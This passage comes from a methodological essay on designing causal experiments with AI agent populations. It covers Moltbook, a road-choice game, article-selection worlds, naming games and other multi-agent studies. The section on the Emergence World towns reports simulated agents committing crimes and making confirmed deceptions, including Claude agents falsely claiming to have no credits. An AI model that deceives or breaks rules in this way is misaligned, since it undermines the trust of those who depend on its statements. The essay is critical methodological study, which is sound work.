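Assigning votes at random would settle most of this dispute. In 2013, Lev Muchnik and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with votes on a platform for human users. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite its main finding, that a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. That finding is about how other users vote, so a trial on agents would instead need to measure what the agent that wrote the post does next.

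In such a trial, the platform could divide agents into two groups at random. For two weeks, it would give each new post from the first group one extra upvote soon after it appeared, and give the second group's posts none. The researchers would then compare how often the agents in each group posted and how closely their posts matched their personas. Apart from chance differences, the groups would have the same mix of models, personas and attentive owners, and would be exposed to the same token surges. Any difference in results beyond chance would therefore be an effect of the extra upvotes.

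To learn whether votes steer content, the platform could instead give an extra vote to randomly chosen posts from each agent. If agents learn from approval, their later writing should become more like the posts that received the extra vote. This is the test Li and colleagues ran, except that these votes would be unrelated to a post's quality, its timing or its author's plans.

An extra vote may signal approval to a post's author. If votes also affect where posts appear in other agents' feeds, the post may attract more comments, and the author may respond to those. Posts without the extra vote may then lose attention, which would exaggerate the difference between the two groups. Logs of what each agent downloaded, and of any prompt from its owner, would help show how the vote had its effect.

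### What makes an accident informative

Outside researchers usually can't hand out votes, but an outage or a new rule sometimes changes conditions for them. For such a natural experiment to support a causal claim, the timing of the event must be unrelated to what the agents were about to do anyway. The event must also affect the outcome only through the factor under study. Finally, researchers need an estimate of what would have happened without it, which usually comes from a similar group that the event did not touch:

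effect = change in the affected group − change in the unaffected group

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as a wave of new users, but not the effect of a second event that hit only the affected group.

### The Moltbook outage

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used an outage to study how much of the site's behaviour came from people. (This is Ning Li, who had no part in the feedback study.) There was strong reason to suspect human involvement, because security researchers had found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and journalists had found that an exposed database let people post as any agent.

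Li concludes that one person used a script to run four accounts whose activity looked coordinated. The accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of the total in the first ten days. On 877 posts where at least two of them appeared, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

To detect human involvement more widely, Li relied on a timer in OpenClaw, the software that runs the agents. The timer wakes an agent at set intervals to check Moltbook, initially every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at regular intervals, while prompts from a person would break the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

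CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li treats a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a score above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting. Of 55,932 agents, 9,838 had the five posts needed for a score. Of those, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1.0.

However, an agent can post at irregular times without a person's involvement. The timer only wakes the agent, which then decides whether to post. If it posts at random on a fraction p of its checks, its expected score over a long record is √(1 − p). An agent running on its own that posts on one check in ten would score about 0.95, and it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its checks to score below 0.5. The 15.3% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many agents ran on their own.

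Li looked for support in other signs of human involvement, such as promotional content and owners whose accounts on X had no followers. In the first ten days of data, both became somewhat more common as timing became less regular. Over the full 14 days, both were barely related to timing, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.04 for each. The outage therefore remained the main test of the method.

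A security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January and cancelled every agent's login credentials, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents posting in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and takes this as confirmation that irregular timing is a sign of human operation.

Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, which weakens that conclusion. Agents with attentive owners would return first whatever their earlier posts were like, and an owner who reconnects an agent promptly may not have told it what to write. At most, the early returns could show that irregular agents tend to have attentive owners.

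The outage may also have caused the irregular timing. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours but is cut off for 44. Its gaps might be 4, 4, 4, 4 and 44 hours, which have an average of 12, a standard deviation of 16 and a score of 1.33. Li removed gaps shorter than a second but describes no correction for the outage. Without that correction, this agent would need 77 regular gaps to bring its score below 1.0, and a 14-day record can contain only about 73. Any agent on a strict four-hour schedule that posted both before and after the outage would count as human-influenced. Agents that joined later would have no such gap, so the outage alone could make the early returners look unusual.

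The comparison figure of 36.9% is also out of date. It matches the ten-day analysis, in which agents needed only three posts to be scored and 2,877 of 7,807 scored above 1.0. The overall share in the later analysis is 54.8%, which reduces the difference from 51 percentage points to 33, assuming that reclassifying the agents would leave the 87.7% unchanged.

Even the time of the restart is uncertain. Li gives it as 13:25 UTC on 3 February, 68 hours after the stated shutdown. A restart at the same time on 2 February would fit the reported 44-hour shutdown, and the data include comments from that day. If the site returned on 2 February, the "first six hours" in the analysis began a day late. The paper also reports that the share of agents with regular timing peaked at 47.9% after the restart, which is hard to reconcile with a return led by agents with irregular timing.

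Li then traced six widely reported themes, including a religion based on crustaceans, to the first agent that posted about each. Three of those agents had irregular timing, one was in the middle range, and two had posted too little to classify. Because none had regular timing, Li infers that people were probably behind the most dramatic content. Four classifiable agents are too few to support this inference. In the ten-day analysis, 26.5% of agents had regular timing, so a random sample of four agents would include none with regular timing 29% of the time.

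Changes in content after the restart are also hard to interpret. Posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.14%, and Li infers that they had depended on human effort. Use of the phrase "my human" also fell, from 17.2% to 7.0%, but Li attributes this to a disruption to the topics that the site suggested. The outage changed both who was posting and what else was on the site, so either explanation could apply to either fall. Li acknowledges that the method has never been tested on agents whose human involvement was known, and proposes a controlled experiment with such agents.

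### Six changes to the instructions

Changes to Moltbook's instruction files can be timed more precisely. Each time agents check the site, they download a checklist and carry it out, so a new version soon reaches all of them. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the site's three instruction files and identified six changes. They measured behaviour for seven days before and after each change, except the last, which had only four days of later data.

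| Date | Change | Before and after | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day | No visible effect | The outage began |
| 5 February | Checks every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with any comment: 90.1% to 32.0% | Mass commenting; new limits on 8 February; token surge |
| 8 February | First-day limits of 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community | Actions on an agent's first day: 32.91 to 3.96 | Token surge; nearly three times as many new agents |
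| 14 February | Ban on crypto promotion in the largest community | Crypto posts there: 24,055 to 4,167 a day | The token surge had just peaked |
| 25 February | Puzzle before a post becomes public; looser rules on following | All posts: 12,176 to 31,629 a day; spam: 8.3% to 15.6% | Two changes at once; new checklist days later |
| About 1 March | Redesigned checklist | All posts: 33,868 to 17,616 a day | The late-February surge was in the earlier period |

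Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude from these results that hard constraints work and that soft guidance does nothing until it becomes a step in the checklist. Agents do follow the files in some respects, but the individual effects are much less certain than the size of the measured changes suggests. Every agent received the new files, so there was no control group, and the periods around successive file changes overlap.

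The comment limit is a hard constraint, but it seems to have had no effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that a later influx of agents hid its effect, but the site cannot have been enforcing it on the four accounts that Li traced to one operator. On 5 February, when the limit was 100, those accounts posted 118,199 comments, an average of almost 30,000 each.

After the switch to half-hourly checks, the median wait for a first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds and far fewer posts received any comment, although more frequent checks should have made replies quicker. The change may have led agents to post more than others could answer. But the token surge also came in the week after the switch. Feng and colleagues date it to 9 February, when token messages made up 96% of the day's posts. Few agents would have had a reason to reply to those messages.

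This change also affects the timing scores in *The Moltbook Illusion*, whose data run past 5 February. An agent that posted at every check, with ten gaps of four hours followed by forty of half an hour, would score 1.17 and count as human-influenced because the site had changed its timer.

For the crypto ban, the published shares allow a rough comparison with posts that the ban didn't cover. Crypto made up 40.5% of the largest community's posts before the ban and 35.7% afterwards. Other posts there must have fallen by 79%, from about 35,300 a day to 7,500, while crypto posts fell by 83%. If crypto posts had fallen only as much as the others, there would have been about 5,100 a day instead of 4,167. On this estimate, the ban left crypto posts 18% below what they would otherwise have been, a much smaller effect than the headline figure.

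Even the 18% may be too high. The site probably introduced the ban in response to the surge, and a surge that has just peaked is likely to subside with or without a new rule.

The figures for late February and early March have a similar problem. Posts per day rose by 160% after the change of 25 February, then fell by 48% after the new checklist. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the fall to an instruction not to post merely because time had passed. The fall could equally be the end of a temporary surge, since posting remained above its level before 25 February.

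The division between hard and soft rules is also unclear. The crypto ban and the line about posting less are sentences in a text file, just like the advice to upvote good posts. The new checklist told agents to upvote every post and comment they enjoyed. The share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with upvotes fell from 62.5% to 60.9%.

The limits on new agents appear to have had the largest effect, with first-day actions per agent falling 88%. Yet posts per new agent fell only from 3.78 to 3.57, still above the supposed maximum of three. If the other actions were comments, those fell from about 29 per agent to 0.4, far below the permitted 20. The limit alone could explain this drop only if a few very active newcomers had written most of the earlier comments. Alternatively, many of the agents that arrived during the token surge may never have commented.

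These limits allow a better test because they expire 24 hours after an agent joins. If they reduce commenting, an agent should start commenting much more at the 24-hour mark, whatever day it joined, and agents that joined before 8 February should show no such jump. A token surge or an outage would affect agents at different times after joining, so it could not easily produce the same pattern.

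## Which experiments show that a condition changes how a group behaves?

Researchers can show that a condition changes a group's behaviour by running many separate groups, setting the condition in some of them and comparing the groups as wholes. Treating only some of the agents in one group, such as by giving random upvotes to half the agents on Moltbook, is less reliable because the treated agents can affect the untreated ones, a problem statisticians call interference.

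### Agents that share a road

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied a game in which interference is easy to see. Every morning, a group of language-model agents chooses between two identical roads. A road that carries n of the N agents takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so both roads take 60 minutes when the agents split evenly. Before choosing, each agent reads a message. One message gives the previous day's travel times, and another names the road that was less crowded and warns that many drivers may switch to it. About 70% of the agents took the road that had been less crowded when they all read the travel times, compared with about 4% when they all read the warning.

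Suppose a researcher warns ten agents in a group of 20 and gives the other ten the travel times. The researcher finds that each agent behaves as it would in a group where everyone reads the same message. Seven of the unwarned agents take the quieter road, and almost none of the warned agents do. The journey takes 48 minutes on the quieter road, which has seven agents, and 72 minutes on the other, which has 13. The warned agents average about 72 minutes and the unwarned agents about 55, so the warning appears to add 17 minutes to the average journey.

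That figure is a poor guide to how the warning affects a group. When Ezaki and colleagues ran groups of 20 agents, the average journey took 71 minutes with no agents warned and 69 with ten warned, so the group as a whole lost nothing. In the example, the unwarned agents do well partly because the warned agents leave them a clear road. Warning all 20 agents raised the average to 95 minutes, 24 more than with no warnings.

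An ordinary trial assumes that the outcome for agent i depends only on its own treatment, zᵢ. With interference, it depends on the treatment of every agent in the group:

Yᵢ(z₁, z₂, …, z_N)

There are more than a million ways to assign 20 agents to be treated or untreated. Researchers usually want to compare two of them, everyone treated and nobody treated, but one group can't be in both states at once. Ferrarotti and colleagues warn that interference invalidates the standard assumptions of causal inference unless the experimental design accounts for it. They add that interference is easier to manage with AI agents than with people, because researchers can replay an interaction with a different prompt.

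### Three ways to deal with interference

The simplest remedy is to give every agent in a run the same condition and to use separate runs, or worlds, for different conditions. Agents within a world can influence each other freely, because that influence is part of the result.

When there is only one copy of a platform, researchers can divide its agents into clusters that interact mainly among themselves and randomly assign each cluster to a condition. This reduces interference between conditions but doesn't remove it if some agents interact across clusters. Moltbook's communities would be hard to isolate in this way because many of them share users.

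The third remedy is to model each agent's exposure. The researcher assumes that an agent's outcome depends on its own treatment and on a summary of the other agents' treatments, such as the share treated, and then varies that share. Ezaki and colleagues did this with three groups of 20 agents at each level. Imbalance is the average distance between the share of agents on a road and one half, so it is 0 when the agents split evenly and 0.5 when they all take the same road.

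| Agents warned, out of 20 | Imbalance | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 71 min |
| 5 | 0.14 | 65 min |
| 10 | 0.20 | 69 min |
| 15 | 0.35 | 80 min |
| 20 | 0.47 | 95 min |

Warning a quarter of the agents made traffic on the two roads more balanced, but warning all of them made it far less balanced. If a share x of the agents is warned and each agent keeps its usual habit, the roads are equally busy when 0.70(1 − x) + 0.04x = 0.50, so the turning point is at about x = 0.30.

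The calculation is less accurate about the size of the imbalance. With five warned agents, it predicts 0.03, but the actual figure was 0.14. Ezaki and colleagues attribute the gap to variation from round to round and to changes in how agents behave in a mixed group. An exposure model can therefore give the right shape but the wrong size, which is a reason to prefer whole worlds when researchers have the resources to run them.

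### Ten worlds choosing what to read

*Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, 2026) tests whether seeing other agents' choices changes what a group reads. It uses whole worlds, a design that comes from the Music Lab experiment (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), in which people chose songs in separate worlds and only some of them could see what earlier participants had chosen.

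Chupilkin's agents were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each one read the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, and listed those it would choose to read in full. It could pick any number, including none. The agents were divided into ten worlds of 100, and within each world they chose one after another, with no memory of earlier decisions. In five "social" worlds, each agent also saw how many earlier agents in its own world had picked each article, while agents in the five independent worlds did not.

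| Outcome (lowest and highest world in brackets) | Independent worlds | Social worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Selections per agent | 17.29 | 14.32 |
| Total selections in a world | 1,729 (1,717–1,745) | 1,432 (1,404–1,449) |
| Articles with at least one selection in a world | 74.8 (68–79) | 53.4 (52–55) |
| Gini coefficient | 0.753 (0.747–0.761) | 0.844 (0.842–0.847) |
| Average difference between two worlds | 0.073 | 0.106 |

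The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the selections fall across articles:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |cᵢ − cⱼ| / (2PC)

Here cᵢ is the number of selections article i received, P is the number of articles and C is the total number of selections. A value of 0 means every article received the same number, and values near 1 mean a few articles received almost all of them. The last row of the table compares how two worlds under the same condition divided their selections. There, 0.106 means 10.6% of one world's selections would have to move to other articles to match the other world's.

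Agents in social worlds chose fewer articles and concentrated on a smaller set than agents in independent worlds. The overall rankings of articles in the two conditions were similar, with a correlation of 0.953, but 80% of selections went to about 13 articles in a social world, compared with about 23 in an independent one. Early leads that arose by chance also lasted longer in social worlds. An article that was ten percentage points ahead of expectations among the first ten agents was still 3.09 points ahead among the next 90 in the social worlds, compared with 0.19 points in the independent ones.

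Some of these differences could arise because social worlds made fewer selections. To check, Chupilkin randomly removed selections until every world had 1,404. The Gini coefficients barely changed, but the gap in the last row of the table fell from 0.033 to 0.020, so about two-fifths of the extra variation between social worlds came from their smaller number of selections.

The cause of the shorter lists is less clear. Agents in the social worlds saw the counts and also read a text explaining that earlier agents had made selections. The first agent in each social world read this text when every count was still zero, and these five agents chose two fewer articles on average than their counterparts in the independent worlds. With only five pairs of agents, the 95% interval runs from 6.97 fewer to 2.97 more, which includes both no effect and the full reduction of 2.97 articles seen over the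 whole experiment. A third condition, with the same text and counts fixed at zero, would show the effect of the text alone.

### Why 500 agents can count as 24

Each condition had 500 agents, but agents in the same world influence one another, so they aren't 500 independent pieces of evidence. The intra-world correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation among agents that comes from differences between worlds. With k worlds of m agents each, the equivalent number of independent agents is:

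km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For five worlds of 100 agents and a correlation of 0.2 between agents in the same world, the effective sample size is 500 / 20.8, or about 24. Adding more agents to the same worlds hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of worlds divided by the correlation (k/ρ), which is 25 here. Adding five more worlds of the same size would double the effective sample size to about 48.

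The value of 0.2 is an illustration. In Chupilkin's social worlds, the average number of selections per agent ranged only from 14.0 to 14.5, so the real correlation for that outcome was probably much lower. In the naming game described earlier, the correlation reaches 1 once a group has agreed on a letter, because all 24 agents then use it. Forty groups therefore provide 40 independent results, not 960.

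Researchers can avoid estimating the correlation by treating each world as one result. In Chupilkin's experiment, every social world had a higher Gini coefficient than every independent world. If the counts made no difference, any five of the ten worlds would be equally likely to have the highest values. There are 252 ways to pick five worlds from ten, and only two of them separate the conditions completely, one in each direction. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 2/252, or about 0.008. The number of selections and the number of articles covered give the same p-value.

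The number of worlds limits how small a p-value can be, however large the effect is:

| Design | Possible arrangements | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 worlds against 3 | 20 | 0.100 |
| 4 worlds against 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 worlds against 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 5 matched pairs | 32 | 0.063 |
| 10 matched pairs | 1,024 | 0.002 |

A comparison of three treated worlds with three control worlds can't reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05, even with thousands of agents in each world. The matched-pairs rows apply when each treated world has a partner with the same starting conditions, because the researcher can then swap labels only within a pair. Chupilkin showed the articles in the same order in matching worlds, so a strict analysis would use the limit of 0.063. But the order probably had little effect on a world's totals, so 0.008 is a reasonable guide.

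### A random head start

Chupilkin's second experiment tested whether early popularity causes later popularity. In the first experiment, an article might have been ahead early because it suited something particular about that world, so in the second Chupilkin assigned early popularity at random.

Chupilkin ran 20 new social worlds, arranged in ten pairs, with ten agents in each world. Chupilkin picked 20 articles of middling appeal, each chosen earlier by between 10% and 70% of independent agents. For each pair of worlds, a random draw split these articles into two sets of ten. In one world, every article in the first set began with five selections and every article in the second set began with none. In the other world, the starting counts were reversed. All 114 articles stayed on the list.

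Agents chose articles with a head start 60.00% of the time and the same articles without one 14.45% of the time, a difference of 45.55 percentage points (95% interval 41.20 to 49.90). The difference was positive in all ten pairs. Each article appeared under both conditions, so article quality can't explain the result. The gap was 43.40 points among the first five agents and 47.70 among the last five, so there was no sign that it shrank.

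Interference affects this experiment too, but between articles instead of agents. Each article without a head start competed with ten that had one. The selection rate for articles without a head start was 14.45%, close to the bottom of the range from which Chupilkin had picked the articles, so the head starts may have taken selections away from them. Chupilkin describes the result as the advantage of a head start when half the eligible articles receive one. Measuring how much a head start helps one article would require comparison worlds in which no article has one.

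The worlds were also short. For the first agent in each, the artificial counts were the only sign of what others had chosen. A head start of five might matter much less in a world where agents had already made hundreds of selections.

### Conventions and committed minorities

The naming-game experiments by Flint Ashery and colleagues also treat the whole group as the unit of analysis. The researchers ran 40 groups for each of two Llama 3 models, 27 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20 for Llama 2. Running many groups let them see that some letters became the convention more often than others, a pattern that can't be seen in a single group.

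This preference appeared even when individual agents started with none. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time on their first move, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. After one interaction, they nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch, so the split remained even. By the third interaction, they chose M 56.3% of the time.

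The change came from how the agents responded to mixed experience. An agent that had played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. An agent that had played the reverse, Q against M and then M against Q, chose Q only 45.1% of the time. The two figures would be equal if the agents treated the letters alike. A test of single agents with no history would have missed this small bias, which grew because agents increasingly met others that favoured M.

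Flint Ashery and colleagues also measured how many committed agents, the planted minority described earlier, it took to overturn a convention in the two-letter game. It took more of them to overturn the letter that groups tended to favour than the other letter. The share required ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2, compared with about 25% in earlier experiments with people.

With Llama 3.1, groups that began in agreement on the less favoured letter switched to the other one even without committed agents. Groups with no committed agents were therefore an essential comparison, because a researcher who had run only groups with a committed minority would have attributed the switch to the minority.

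The contrast between 2% (one agent in a group of 48) and 67% is hard to attribute to the models alone. The Llama 3 groups had 48 agents that remembered three interactions, while the other groups had 24 agents that remembered five. An agent with a shorter memory forgets the old convention sooner, which could make a group easier to convert.

Barrie and Törnberg object that the naming game simulation's code narrows an agent's options to the last letter that matched, which would make repeating that letter trivial. Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that this rule is a standard part of the naming game. The rule is the same in every world, so it can't explain why a larger committed minority converts a group and a smaller one doesn't. It could still affect how large the minority has to be.

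### Four messages about two roads

The main part of the road study compared four daily messages, with ten worlds for each. Every world had 50 agents based on GPT-5.4 mini and lasted 60 rounds.

| Daily message | Imbalance | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 96 min |
| Yesterday's travel times | 0.23 | 71 min |
| Tip naming the less crowded road | 0.13 | 64 min |
| The same tip with the warning | 0.47 | 95 min |

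The two worst results look alike but came from opposite behaviour. With no message, about 99% of agents changed roads each morning, so the crowd moved back and forth. With the warning, only 7% changed roads and about 96% stayed together on one road. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the busy road could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 if it alone had switched. Agents rarely did so, even when Ezaki and colleagues continued the worlds to round 100.

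The ten worlds for each message used the same ten starting set-ups, so any two messages can be compared in ten matched pairs. Adding the warning increased imbalance and reduced switching in every pair. If the warning had no effect, the chance of all ten pairs changing in the same direction would be 2/1,024, or 0.00195, which the researchers doubled to 0.0039 because they tested two hypotheses. The experiment involved 118,000 decisions, but the p-value is based on the ten pairs.

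Ezaki and colleagues also changed the message halfway through some runs. When they replaced the warning with travel times in round 31, nearly all the agents moved to the other road at once, and the average journey time fell to 67–74 minutes over rounds 36 to 50. The crowding therefore depended on the current message and wasn't a permanent result of how the group had started.

A factorial design tests every combination of two or more conditions, which shows whether the effect of one depends on another. The road study as a whole wasn't factorial, and Ezaki and colleagues say so, because they added most variations after seeing the main results. But one group of four conditions can be read in this way:

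| | Without travel times | With travel times |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 64 min | 80 min |
| Tip and warning | 95 min | 86 min |

Adding travel times made journeys 16 minutes longer when agents received only the tip, but 9 minutes shorter when they also received the warning. The warning added 31 minutes without travel times and 6 minutes with them, a difference that its average effect would hide. The evidence is somewhat weaker than for the main comparison, because the researchers ran the combinations with travel times about four weeks later, with five worlds each. They repeated the original warning condition alongside these later runs and found no sign that the model had changed.

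The effect of the warning also depends on the model. It added about 3 minutes to the average journey with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither model's groups became stuck on one road. With GPT-5.4 mini, the average journey under the warning took 70 to 75 minutes when the model could reason before answering and about 92 minutes when it could not. With GPT-6 Luna at its default setting, groups became stuck even when they received only the tip. These results are too specific to particular models and messages to support a general law that warnings cause crowding.

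### People and agents on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited people to play the game in groups of 20. In 12 all-human groups, average travel time was close to 62 minutes whether participants saw the travel times or the warning. The researchers then ran 24 mixed groups, all with the warning.

| Agents in a group of 20 | People's average | Agents' average | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
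| 5 | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 61.3 min |
| 10 | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 61.9 min |
| 15 | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 71.0 min |

People in groups with 15 agents had journeys more than 18 minutes shorter than people in all-human groups, because the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. This is another case of interference, and it is not visible in the group average. Comparing people and agents within one group also gives little evidence of how either would do without the other.

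The mixed groups came in eight blocks, each with one group of every composition. Imbalance rose with the number of agents in all eight blocks, which gives a one-sided p-value of 1/256, or 0.0039. This assumes that the blocks are independent, but some shared a recruitment period. The researchers combined such blocks into single units in two different ways. The pattern remained just as consistent, but with fewer independent units, the smallest possible p-values were 1/16 (0.063) and 1/4 (0.25).

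People also weren't assigned to groups entirely at random. Groups that needed more people filled up first, so composition was linked to when participants arrived. Ezaki and colleagues acknowledge this and say they authorised some replacement groups after seeing early results. They also list limits on the whole study, including that the game has only two identical roads and gives immediate feedback, and that every prompt told the agents to consider how other drivers might react, which may have encouraged them to second-guess one another. The comparison between all-human and all-agent groups is weaker still, because their sessions took place at different times and only the people were paid.

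### One town for each model

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared language models by using them to control the agents in five simulated towns for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used all four. Each town had ten agents and the same roles, rules and starting resources. The agents could move between more than 40 places, trade, vote on laws and commit crimes, and they died if they ran out of energy. The researchers all work at Emergence AI, which built the platform.

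The crime figures in the table come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own account. The deception figures come from the paper, which counts only false statements that the researchers could check against the simulation's records.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
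| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |

Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about how the models rank. They say they ran each set-up "several times" but don't give the number, and their figures come from one run per town. They report that each town's general behaviour was similar across runs, while the exact numbers varied. The press still treated these results as a ranking, as in the headline of Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*.

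With one published world per model, the results can't show how much two towns with the same model would differ. The unpublished runs might show this, and Akkil and colleagues would only need to publish the number of runs and the main outcomes of each. If Claude's agents had all survived in five runs and Grok's had all died in five, the comparison would be as strong as Chupilkin's. With three runs each, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.1.

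Even the single runs are hard to rank by safety. Claude's town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions, mostly agents falsely claiming to have no credits left. The crime figures for the mixed town are also inconsistent. The company reports 352 crimes, but the paper's counts for each agent add up to 237.

The paper's claim that an agent's behaviour depends partly on its neighbours is based on the mixed town. Grok agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed one. The claim is plausible, and the road game shows a similar dependence across many more worlds. But one agent committed all three Claude crimes, and the Grok town lasted only about four days, so its rate describes a short period in a collapsing society.

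Individual agents also differed widely. Of the three agents in the mixed town that ran on Gemini, two committed 114 and 102 crimes, while the third committed three. Each had a different role and different relationships, either of which might explain the gap. Akkil and colleagues argue that the model matters more than the role, because the "risk researcher" broke rules far more often when it ran on Grok than when it ran on Claude. But those two agents lived in different towns, so their surroundings also differed. Running several mixed towns and varying which model played each role would help separate these influences.

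### When several things change at once

A comparison can also fail because the groups differ in more than the condition of interest. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test of whether agents find more software vulnerabilities when they work together. In the coordinated version, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and could look anywhere. In the independent version, each agent searched a section of code the researchers assigned to it.

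With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21. But the coordinated agents used 27 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents. Per million tokens, the coordinated agents found 9.9 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 3.2, so adjusting for token use reduces the coordinated agents' advantage from nearly 13 times as many vulnerabilities to about three times as many.

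The search areas also differed. Roughly half of the coordinated agents' discoveries were outside the core directories where the independent agents had been told to focus. Counting only the core directories leaves the coordinated agents with about 133 discoveries, or 4.9 per million tokens. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this measure. The coordinated agents' remaining advantage is about 1.5 times, but the comparison reports only one total for each method, so chance could account for some or all of it.

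Dividing by tokens is also only a rough correction, because it assumes that the independent agents would have kept finding vulnerabilities at the same rate with four times the budget. Their rate might have fallen as the easiest vulnerabilities in a fixed area ran out. The two methods found only 12 vulnerabilities in common, which suggests that where the agents searched strongly affected what they found.

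To isolate coordination, researchers could run 45 agents with and without the forum, and either assign their search areas or let them choose. This gives four conditions:

| | Assigned areas | Free choice of area |
|---|---|---|
| No forum | Independent agents, as in Anthropic's test | Independent agents that choose where to look |
| Forum | Agents that share findings from fixed areas | Coordinated agents, as in Anthropic's test |

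Anthropic's test compares agents that have both a forum and free choice of where to search with agents that have neither, so it can't separate the effects of the two. Adding the two missing conditions, a forum without free choice and free choice without a forum, would show whether agents benefit from talking to one another or from being able to search where they expect to find something. Each condition would have at least five worlds, all with the same token budget and the same checks on reported vulnerabilities.

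## What does changing an agent's concepts reveal about how its team works?

If a researcher overwrites an agent's estimate of where its teammate is and the team then fails, the team's success depended on that estimate. Comparing whole groups, as in the road and reading experiments, shows that a condition matters but not which information the agents use to respond to it. Changing a concept can show which information they use, provided the researcher can find the concept inside the agent and change nothing else. If the team performs just as well after the change, the result is harder to interpret, because agents can work together without keeping track of one another.

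### An agent that decides through named concepts

In 2022, Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck policy, which lets researchers change an agent's concepts, in *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*. Niko Grupen's thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, gives the full account. The design adapts an image classifier that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues built in 2020. Their network estimated features that a doctor would recognise in a knee scan, such as bone spurs, and graded the severity of arthritis from those estimates alone.

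A concept bottleneck policy has the same two steps:

ĉ = f(o)

a ~ π(a | ĉ)

Here o is the agent's observation, ĉ is its list of concept estimates and a is its action. In the cooking game, o is the agent's own position and orientation plus an image of the 25 grid squares around it. The estimates cover where each agent is, which way it faces and whether it holds a tomato, a dish or soup. They also cover what is in the pot and how far the soup has cooked. The agent then picks one of eight actions, such as moving left or interacting with an object. The observation can affect the action only through the estimates, so overwriting an estimate removes the information it carried.

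Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L = L_RL + λL_C

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. L_C adds up the errors in the concept estimates, measured against true values from the simulator. The error is the squared difference for a quantity such as position, and the log loss for a yes-or-no concept, which is largest when the agent is confident and wrong. The weight λ, set to 0.1 in the cooking tests, controls how much concept errors count. These errors do not enter the reward, so an agent is not rewarded for avoiding situations where the concepts are hard to estimate.

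The effect of overwriting a trained agent's estimates, for example with zeros, is the resulting loss of expected total reward:

effect = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, π(ĉ)) ] − E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, π(c̄)) ]

Here r is the reward at time t, sₜ is the state of the game and c̄ is the altered list of estimates. A large positive effect means the team did much worse with the altered list. All the agents keep acting while the false value is in place, so the effect includes whatever the teammates do in response.

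### What the cooks need to know

Grupen trained ten policies in the cooking game and ran each for 100 games with each of five random seeds. Of the two pairs described earlier, only the pair that had divided the labour needed its teammate estimates.

Four kitchen layouts provided a check on the method. In the "impassable" kitchen, a counter separates the agents and each can reach only some of what the recipe needs, so we know in advance that they have to cooperate by passing items across. Overwriting the teammate estimates there cut the reward to nearly zero for every policy. In the basic kitchen, where either agent can cook alone, the average loss of reward was much smaller. In the other two layouts, passing items saved time but wasn't essential, and the loss was substantial but not total.

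These averages can hide differences between teams in the same kitchen. A moderate average loss could mean that every team depended somewhat on teammate information or that half depended on it completely. The second explanation is closer for the basic kitchen, where some teams collapsed and others lost nothing.

Grupen overwrote the coordinating agents' teammate concepts one at a time to find out which ones they used. Only overwriting the teammate's orientation clearly reduced performance. Orientation may reveal what a teammate is doing, although position or carried items seem more useful. In the pair that divided the labour, the tomato carrier mostly faced south, towards the tomatoes, or east, towards the pot. Performance fell by a similar amount when Grupen used directions that the agents had often met in normal play, so unfamiliar inputs probably did not cause the drop.

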